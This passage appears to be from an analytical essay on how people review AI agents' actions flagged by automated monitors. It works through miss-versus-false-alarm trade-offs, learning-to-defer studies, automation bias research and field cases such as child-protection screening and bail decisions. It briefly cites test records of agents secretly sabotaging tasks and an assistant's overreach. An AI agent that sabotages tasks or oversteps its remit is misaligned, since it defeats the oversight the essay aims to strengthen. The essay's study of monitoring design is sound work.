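Now suppose the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, clears 86.4% of the harmful flags, and clears 97 of the harmless ones. (Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts.) Releasing the actions this reviewer clears adds 7.8 misses and removes 97 wrongful blocks, so it is better than blocking them only if a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful block. For a reviewer who cleared flags at random, the threshold would be about 11, because there are about 11 false alarms for each correct flag, so the inattentive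 reviewer's judgment is only slightly better than chance.

The break-even point depends on the monitor, the base rate and the reviewer. If the monitor raised only 40 false alarms instead of 100, the careful reviewer would break even at about 21, because there would be fewer wrongful blocks to remove. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 10, the figure would drop to about 5. The case for letting people release flagged actions therefore weakens as monitors become more precise and as harmful actions become more common.

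A second automated check can also have the power to release blocked actions, as the slower second pass does in Claude Code. On 10,000 real actions, it removed about 810 wrongful blocks. It also raised the miss rate for real oversteps from 6.6% to 17%, which would mean about one more miss if 10 of those actions had been harmful. On that assumption, the second pass is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. Its benefit is this large mainly because the first filter raises so many false alarms. The estimate is rough, since the miss rates come from only 52 cases.

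The harm from a miss is harder to establish. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 50 to running an action that should have been blocked, and 1 to needlessly referring a safe action to a person. Applied to blocks, that ratio would just justify letting the careful reviewer release them (90 units of harm added, 95 saved), but not the inattentive one (389 added, 97 saved). Turan chose the ratio for illustration and acknowledges that it drives the results. With these values, the policy with the lowest total penalty for his monitor was to refer almost everything to a person.

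No single ratio between the harm of a wrongly allowed action and the harm of a wrongful block suits every case. A wrongful block often does little harm, because the agent finds another way to do the task, as it did after four of the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex. Deleting a branch that someone can restore may do as much harm as a few such blocks, while leaking customer records may do as much as many thousands. A reviewer who should be able to override a block on the deletion should not necessarily be able to override one on the leak, which is a good argument for distinguishing soft denials from hard ones.

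The same method gives a value for letting the reviewer block actions the monitor did not flag. If the careful reviewer read all 9,891 unflagged actions, they would catch 0.8 harmful actions on average and wrongly block about 495 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is more than about 620 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, before counting the time spent reading. If the reviewer's misses correlate with the monitor's at 0.41, the threshold rises to about 1,600 times. Reviewing unflagged actions is therefore not worthwhile for most routine actions, but it may be for a few irreversible ones.

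### Assigning authority case by case

A suspicion score can be used to decide which actions a person should judge if it is calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 of the actions scored at 5% really are harmful. Suppose the reviewer is the careful one from before, and allowing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If the reviewer's time is not counted, the best policy is to run any action with less than about a 0.12% chance of being harmful, block any with more than about 8.7%, and ask the reviewer about the rest. If reviewing an action is counted as a tenth as bad as a wrongful block, the range for human review narrows to between 0.37% and 7.8%.

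This policy blocks the most suspicious actions without sending them to the reviewer. Even a careful reviewer would release a fifth of the harmful ones, and at high suspicion scores those releases would do more harm than wrongly blocking harmless actions.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes this two-threshold arrangement as a simple form of learning to defer, in which a model learns when to decide and when to pass a case to someone else. Earlier methods had the model hand over whatever it was unsure about. Madras and colleagues argue that it should also consider how good the other decision-maker is. If a model is bad at recognising a rare form of skin cancer but the doctor is even worse, the model should decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

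The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and hospital patients. A second model with additional information stood in for the human decision-maker, and the researchers reversed 30% of its verdicts for one group. The second model was less accurate overall than the first, yet the best combinations outperformed both because the system had learned to pass on more cases from the group for which the second model was reliable. Less accurate reviewers can therefore still improve the result if their errors are predictable. No human made decisions in this test, and human errors may be less regular.

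Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the model's best answer. They show that estimating these two probabilities separately and comparing them can work badly when the model has limited capacity or little training data, because training also fits the model to cases that the expert would handle anyway. They instead train the model to answer and to defer jointly, so that it can specialise in the cases it will answer itself.

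In one test, a model and a simulated expert sorted small photographs into ten classes. The expert, based on real people's labels, was right 95.2% of the time. Choosing between the model and the expert by comparing separate confidence estimates gave a combined accuracy of 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. Joint training raised it to 96.3%. The jointly trained model classified only 52% of the photographs, leaving the rest to the expert, and was right about 99.2% of the time on those it classified.

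Combining two checkers can also make a bias worse than in either one alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The rate for tweets in African-American English was higher by 23 percentage points with the model, by 3 with a simulated expert, and by 45 when the system assigned each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident. A company that tests its monitor and reviewers separately could miss a problem like this.

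Learning to defer requires records in which both the correct answer and the expert's verdict are known. Such records are scarce for AI agents, especially for unflagged actions, which reviewers rarely judge. Before it could train such a system, a company would need to plant some harmful actions and have people review some unflagged ones.

### Dividing cases by the model's confidence

A simpler rule is to let the model decide when it is confident and have people decide the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers, which raters had to judge as accurate or inaccurate. Their model checked each sentence up to 50 times with a search engine, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of several human raters instead.

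The model alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the human majority judged 80.6% correctly. Dividing the work between them raised accuracy to 89.3%. The whole gain came from 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence. On those, the model scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. When the raters could see the evidence the model had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

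Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. A majority vote is also more accurate than a single reviewer, and several reviewers will rarely be available when an agent is waiting to run a command. Still, the experiment shows that people can improve on a model that is more accurate than they are.

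Later studies with a wider range of tasks found almost no gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. Dividing the questions between people and the model according to the model's confidence produced 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the model's confidence could not be used to identify which ones. On the questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people only 28.4%. These questions were hard for everyone, and handing them to people lowered accuracy on them.

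The study by Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better checker alone.

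Two of their tasks come close to monitoring agents. One used 511 plans for agents that control a robot, some of them unsafe. People judged 84.7% of the plans correctly, and a small Qwen model judged 76.9% correctly. The best division of cases between them reached 85.5%, and perfect assignment would have reached 90.8%. The other task used 105 records of agents that might have been secretly sabotaging their task. People scored 61.0%, the model 63.8% and the best division 66.7%, while perfect assignment would have reached 83.8%. With so few records, the improvement could be due to chance.

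These results suggest that the obstacle is identifying the cases where the person knows better. The model's uncertainty is a good guide only if people do comparatively well on the cases where it is uncertain, as they did when checking facts. Shi and colleagues also had a language model assign questions by subject, using patterns from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. This improved lie detection but worsened results on questions about culture, and on average it did no better than the model alone.

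The raters in all three studies were paid strangers who knew only what they could read or look up about the cases. A user supervising their own agent also knows what they meant by an instruction, such as whether "old branches" included those on the shared server. Learning to defer is most promising when the person has information that the model lacks, so it would be sensible to apply it by sending questions about the user's intention to the user. None of the three studies tested this.

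## How reviewers respond to a machine's verdict

The calculations in the previous section use fixed error rates for the reviewer. But a reviewer often knows the monitor's verdict before judging an action, and that knowledge can change the judgment. The reviewer may show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's verdict, or its lack of an alert, despite available evidence that it is wrong. The reviewer may also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's verdict even though it is more accurate than one's own.

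Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt, for example by blocking a harmless command because the monitor flagged it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because no prompt appeared. A reviewer's commission error usually delays the agent, whereas an omission error lets a harmful action through both checks. Omission errors also undermine the purpose of a second check, since a reviewer who relaxes whenever the monitor flags nothing will tend to miss the same actions as the monitor.

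### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a flight-simulator experiment published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate.

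The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and the students using it followed the wrong instruction 3.92 times on average (65%), although the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

On the remaining 88 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 and students without it to 72. Across all 100 events, the aid raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have missed that the aid also cut the students' detection of unannounced events from 97% to 59%.

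The students had little trust in the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So a reviewer who expresses doubts about a monitor may still rely on it.

Pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

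Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

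Dratsch and colleagues compared correct advice with wrong advice but made no comparison with unaided reading, so their figures do not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the experiment measured how readers respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

### Misses after a clearance or a low score

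For *Automation bias in action*, a British study, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged the cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full results published in July 2026.

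The eye-tracking suggests that readers examined these images a little less closely. With the tool, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences are small compared with the drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the right spot but ruled out cancer because the tool had not marked it.

False prompts had no such harmful effect. On 14 healthy cases where the tool had wrongly marked something, readers correctly passed 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. The tool displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and on one healthy mammogram it marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had seen something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the tool. The low scores may have reassured the others.

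The reassurance was justified there, but a low score on a real cancer would reassure people in the same way. A reviewer who sees that a monitor rated a command's suspiciousness 10 out of 100 has in effect been told the command is safe, even if the interface labels the score a warning.

This was a small pilot study, and the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening. Every reader also worked alone in the first round and with the tool in the second, so other factors could have contributed to the change.

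In a larger experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart. They saw an AI system's diagnosis and confidence level on one of the two occasions, chosen at random. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI system and 96.4% with it, compared with 90.9% for the AI system alone.

The clinicians used their own judgment as well as the machine's advice. When the machine was right, they corrected 97% of the diagnoses they had got wrong alone. When it was wrong, they changed to a wrong diagnosis in about 24% of the cases they had got right alone. These 132 changes for the worse were far fewer than the 833 for the better, but they made up 45.5% of the 290 errors the clinicians made with the machine's help. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI system had misled them.

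The 45.5% probably overstates the machine's influence, because some of the scans it misdiagnosed were hard and clinicians judged them inconsistently. When clinicians misjudged one of the misdiagnosed scans on their own, they got it right 38% of the time in the round with the machine's advice, even though that advice was wrong. The net effect is a better measure. With the machine's advice, clinicians' accuracy on the scans it misdiagnosed fell from 77% to 67%.

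Most of the overall improvement came from healthy knees, which clinicians recognised 97.4% of the time with help and 86.8% without. They detected only slightly more torn ligaments with help, 93.8% compared with 90.9%, and the difference could be due to chance. A company that uses reviewers mainly to catch harmful actions should therefore be wary of a reported gain in overall accuracy, because detection of harmful actions may have changed much less, or even fallen.

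### Abandoning a machine after seeing it err

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, using data from their applications. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether a person's forecasts (in most experiments, their own) or the model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen how the model performed, some how the person performed, some both, and some neither.

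The model predicted better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted the students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.

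Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly did not lose confidence in the human after seeing the human's larger errors. When they were equally confident in both, most chose the human. They also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this compares separate experiments. A reviewer may therefore judge a monitor more harshly when it contradicts their own verdict than when it contradicts a colleague's.

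In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people are much more willing to use a model when they have a little control over its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount.

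People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average, and they predicted more accurately than the group that could not change the forecasts. In another experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment barely affected people's willingness to use the model. Limited adjustment led to better results over time than unlimited adjustment.

A company could apply this to a monitor by letting reviewers change a suspicion score by a few points and sending larger disagreements to someone with more authority. Reviewers would then have some influence without a general power to release flagged actions. But while a small change to a forecast does little damage, a small change to a suspicion score can take an action below the threshold and let it run. A safer version would let reviewers raise scores freely but lower them only if the action would stay flagged.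 Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could modify a model tolerated its errors better. That tolerance is useful if the errors are false alarms but risky if the model is missing actions it should flag.

### How false alarms lead people to release a correct flag

In the running example, the monitor's flags are wrong 100 times out of 109. About one in six runs of 20 flags will contain no correct flag, so a reviewer can easily spend a long stretch seeing only the monitor's mistakes. Human-factors researchers call the neglect of a useful aid "disuse", and false alarms are a frequent cause, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises their work.

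A reviewer should not treat every flag as proof of harm, but ignoring flags throws away useful evidence. Suppose a flagged command sends data to an unfamiliar address, and that this is 50 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones (an invented figure), whether or not the monitor has flagged them. The flag alone puts the odds of harm at 9 to 100. Multiplying by 50 gives 450 to 100, or a probability of 82%. A reviewer who ignores the flag starts from the base rate of 10 harmful actions to 9,990 harmless ones, so the unfamiliar address raises the probability to only about 5%, and they may release the command despite noticing the address.

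This limits the benefit of lowering the threshold. In the example, the monitor and the careful reviewer together let 2.8 of the ten harmful actions run. A lower threshold might flag all ten, along with hundreds more harmless actions. If the additional false alarms made the reviewer release more than 28% of the harmful actions, more of them would run than before. The British mammography study similarly recommended that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false prompts, but without increasing the number of prompts. More prompts made reading slower.

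None of these experiments varied the number of false alarms to measure the effect on how often people approved correctly flagged actions. The closest evidence on AI agents comes from Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant. People who saw only the actions a model had flagged approved slightly more of the assistant's overreach than people who reviewed everything. The gap was small and the groups were different, but seeing only flagged actions did not make people noticeably stricter.

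### What predicts which bias prevails

The errors people see a machine make strongly affect their willingness to rely on it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a series of experiments that followed up the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, found that aversion to the AI disappeared as its visible errors became smaller or the human's became larger. People in those experiments learned the correct answer, but a reviewer of agent actions mostly sees the monitor's false alarms and rarely its misses.

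The same reviewer may therefore distrust the monitor when it flags something and trust it when it doesn't. The British mammography readers behaved much like this, passing more of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked and overlooking more of the cancers it had missed. Surveys that ask reviewers whether they trust the monitor could miss the problem, since one answer has to cover both reactions.

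The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In an approval prompt, allowing an action may take one keypress, while refusing it means explaining what the agent should do instead. That difference makes reviewers more likely to choose the easier option, whatever they think of the monitor.

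Experience gives some protection, particularly against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI software, which had wrongly marked an aneurysm in half of the scans. The false findings swayed inexperienced readers but not the very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced readers were the most inclined to follow a rating that was too high. The experienced British readers did poorly on cancers the machine missed, which suggests that expertise protects less well when a machine fails to flag a problem, because nothing directs the expert to the place that needs checking.

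Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers who knew little about the subject. The mammography experiments show that experts doing familiar work can show the bias too. In another recent one, from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

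These experiments also contained unusually many machine errors, which may have put readers on their guard. If so, the bias could be stronger in daily work, where the machine is nearly always right. But the readers also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which may have made them less careful, so it is hard to know which way the results are skewed.

Responsibility seems to help only when people feel it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots in an airline-style simulator feel accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made more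 errors of both kinds.

### Whether people do better with a machine than without it

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so their average is informative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which makes results from different tasks comparable.

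People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

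Two tasks from one of those experiments show the difference, both with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The knee-scan experiment is an exception to the average pattern, since the AI was more accurate than the clinicians but the two together did best.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
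| Diagnosing torn knee ligaments | 87.2% | 90.9% | 96.4% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. The knee clinicians partly fit this explanation. They were less accurate than the machine overall, but they had correctly judged 77% of the scans it got wrong.

For AI agents, the average result is a reason against giving people the final say on plainly dangerous commands, since Anthropic's monitor caught these far more often than its testers did. It is also a reason for giving users the final say on what they had asked for, since they know more about that than the monitor does. This evidence is indirect because Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments ended in mid-2023 and did not test monitors of agents.

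In its discussion of human oversight, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment on risk scores for criminal defendants. Green and Chen (2019) gave online workers, rather than judges, pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The score also raised their risk predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

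*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that access to AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both rested partly on the same image. This second mistake makes a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees, because the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper concluded that assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist would usually be better than having a radiologist decide with AI help.

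### Withholding the verdict until the reviewer has decided

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among several techniques that reduce over-reliance by making people think before they receive advice. A company can also use the first verdicts to measure how well reviewers do alone, and the later changes to check whether the monitor corrects them more often than it misleads them, at least on cases where the right answer is known.

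If the queue contains only flagged actions, the reviewer knows the monitor's verdict even when the score is hidden. To conceal it, the company has to mix in actions that the monitor cleared. Adding one cleared action for each of the 109 flagged ones would double the reading. Mixing is easier after actions have run, because before then every additional check holds up an agent. A random audit of cleared actions can likewise mix in flagged ones, since an auditor who knows that the monitor cleared the whole sample may expect to find nothing.

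The monitor's verdict is still valuable evidence, because a flag makes harm about 80 times as likely in the example. The company can use that evidence after the reviewer has decided, through one of the fixed rules in the previous section. For example, a dangerous command might stay blocked if either the monitor or the reviewer's first verdict was against it. The reviewer then doesn't have to work out how much weight the flag deserves, which Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists got wrong.

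Another option is to show reviewers what the machine found without its conclusion. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's labels, confidence and explanations relied on it too much. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence trusted it more appropriately. A reviewer of agent actions could likewise see which files a command would delete, who owns them and whether a backup exists. These facts are useful even if the monitor judged them incorrectly, but they can still mislead the reviewer if the monitor omits an important one.

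The knee-scan researchers proposed hiding the AI system's diagnosis only where it is likely to do harm. Clinicians did worse with the system than without it when its estimated probability of a torn ligament was between about 5% and 53%. The researchers estimated that hiding diagnoses in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by substituting the clinicians' unaided answers in those cases, and did not test the arrangement with clinicians. A clinician who noticed that a diagnosis was missing might also infer that the system's result was uncertain.

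### Explanations, feedback and training

Designers often add explanations so that people can tell when a machine is wrong. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither explanations nor displays of the machine's confidence made a significant difference. Another experiment gave 572 clinicians vignettes of hospital patients, some with diagnoses from a deliberately biased AI model. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model made clinicians less accurate and that explanations did little to prevent this.

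According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone, which may explain the mixed record. If a monitor writes "this deletes the only copy of the customer database", the reviewer can check that in seconds. An explanation such as "this action appears inconsistent with the user's intent" only restates the verdict in more words, and its fluency may just make the verdict more persuasive.

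People may also need to find out whether the explanations were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% credible interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

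The evidence for feedback by itself is weaker. The estimates were 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither was clearly different from zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other features of the studies that provided feedback could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues consider their result promising but not definitive.

Reviewers of AI agents usually get little feedback on whether their decisions were right. If they block a command, nobody finds out what it would have done, and if they release a harmful one, the damage may appear weeks later or never be discovered. A company can create feedback by planting actions it already knows to be harmful or harmless, then telling reviewers whether they judged those actions correctly. The planted actions should include harmful ones that the monitor cleared as well as harmless ones that it flagged.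 If they included only harmless ones that it flagged, reviewers would learn to distrust flags but would learn nothing about how far to trust the monitor when it clears an action.

Training people about automation bias has had limited success. In a second flight-simulator experiment, Skitka's group gave some of the 144 students the usual instructions, told others they must verify every instruction from the aid, and taught others about omission and commission errors. Students given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong prompts. Those told to verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about the two errors followed 2.59, still more than four in ten.

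The experimenters also added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants and had some students work in pairs. Neither change affected either type of error. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, but both members of the pair knew they were responsible for monitoring the instruments. These results give a company little reason to expect much from adding a second reviewer or a banner telling people to check carefully.

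None of these measures reduced omission errors either. The students had learned to question the aid's instructions, but these errors occurred when it gave none.

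## Field evidence where people may overrule the machine

Most of the experiments described so far used planted errors, and the participants knew a wrong answer would harm nobody. Courts, employers, screening clinics and child-protection agencies have let their staff overrule a machine in real cases. Researchers have used the records to work out whether those overrides corrected the machine's errors or added new ones.

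### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect warrant an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses public records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the family's highest score.

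Workers could disregard most scores freely. But if any child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the tool marked the case for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval. A reviewer of AI agents would be in the same position if they could block any action alone but needed a colleague's consent to release a flagged one.

The county later discovered that live database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the tool had displayed some scores that were too low and others that were too high. This fault created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with the ones workers should have seen, using 11,802 reports on which the worker had a real choice.

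Workers overrode the mark and did not investigate in 34% of all cases marked mandatory, and in 43% of those marked by mistake.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underscored cases they visited for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had identified families with real problems. When a case should have carried the mandatory mark, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They corrected scores that were too high only in the top band.

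This result is better than laboratory work on automation bias would predict, because people in those studies often missed problems that the machine had not flagged. But people in the field don't always do this well. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to follow mistakenly light recommendations for violent offences and to discount mistakenly heavy ones.

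The Allegheny workers had information and experience that the model lacked. They had heard the caller's allegations and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which may not be true of later recruits. The tool displayed only a number, without reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

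The workers may have judged each case from the call and the records, and given the score limited weight, without noticing that it was wrong.

The gap between 34% and 43% is also modest. Suppose reviewers of AI agents cleared flags at those rates in the running example, where the monitor raises 100 false alarms and 9 correct flags. They would remove 43 wrongful blocks and add about 3 misses. Letting them release flagged actions would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 14 times as bad as a wrongful block, compared with 11 for a reviewer who cleared flags at random. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because a case marked by mistake may have deserved a 17 instead of an 18, and the family may still have had problems. The corrected score is also only a prediction.

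Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) extended the study with regression analysis and found slight automation bias in the cases that required a supervisor's approval, although workers still overrode the tool appropriately in most of them. Overrides also made the outcome more equal. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did. This held with updated data from the county.

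### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

When a call worker closes a case, no investigator visits, so the county may never learn whether the child was in danger. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. The records contain outcomes only for cases in which somebody made a particular choice. Similarly, an employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, and a court can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

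The problem complicates any comparison between a person and a machine. If an algorithm would have released a defendant whom the judge detained, nobody knows whether the algorithm was right. Analysts cannot assume that the detained defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have had a good reason to detain them.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large US city. The judges decide whether defendants go free before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention, but judges can overrule it for any reason. They overruled it in 18% of 37,855 cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it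 recommended releasing.

For each judge, the researchers calculated

effect of overrides = J − A

where J is the share of the judge's released defendants who then missed court or faced a new arrest, and A is the same share if the algorithm had released an equal proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive result means that the judge's overrides made matters worse. Holding the release rate equal matters because a judge may override the algorithm simply out of a preference for releasing more people, which says nothing about skill at predicting who will misbehave.

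Court records give J directly, but A includes defendants whom the judge detained. To estimate A, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases roughly at random within a shift. Some judges release nearly everybody below a given risk score, so their defendants' behaviour approximates how all such defendants would behave if released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%, then repeated this for other risk scores.

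Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly if released.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same proportion of defendants at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. A judge who can spot risk at all should see less misconduct among the defendants they release than if everyone were released. The average rate among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the judges' choices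 lowered the rate.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and had smaller racial disparities on average. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats this as suggestive evidence because the sample of judges is small.

The judges may have had a goal other than a low overall misconduct rate, such as preventing violent crime. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct separately and with offences weighted by their cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

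### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for repetitive service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The median stay was 99 days and turnover was the firms' main worry, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

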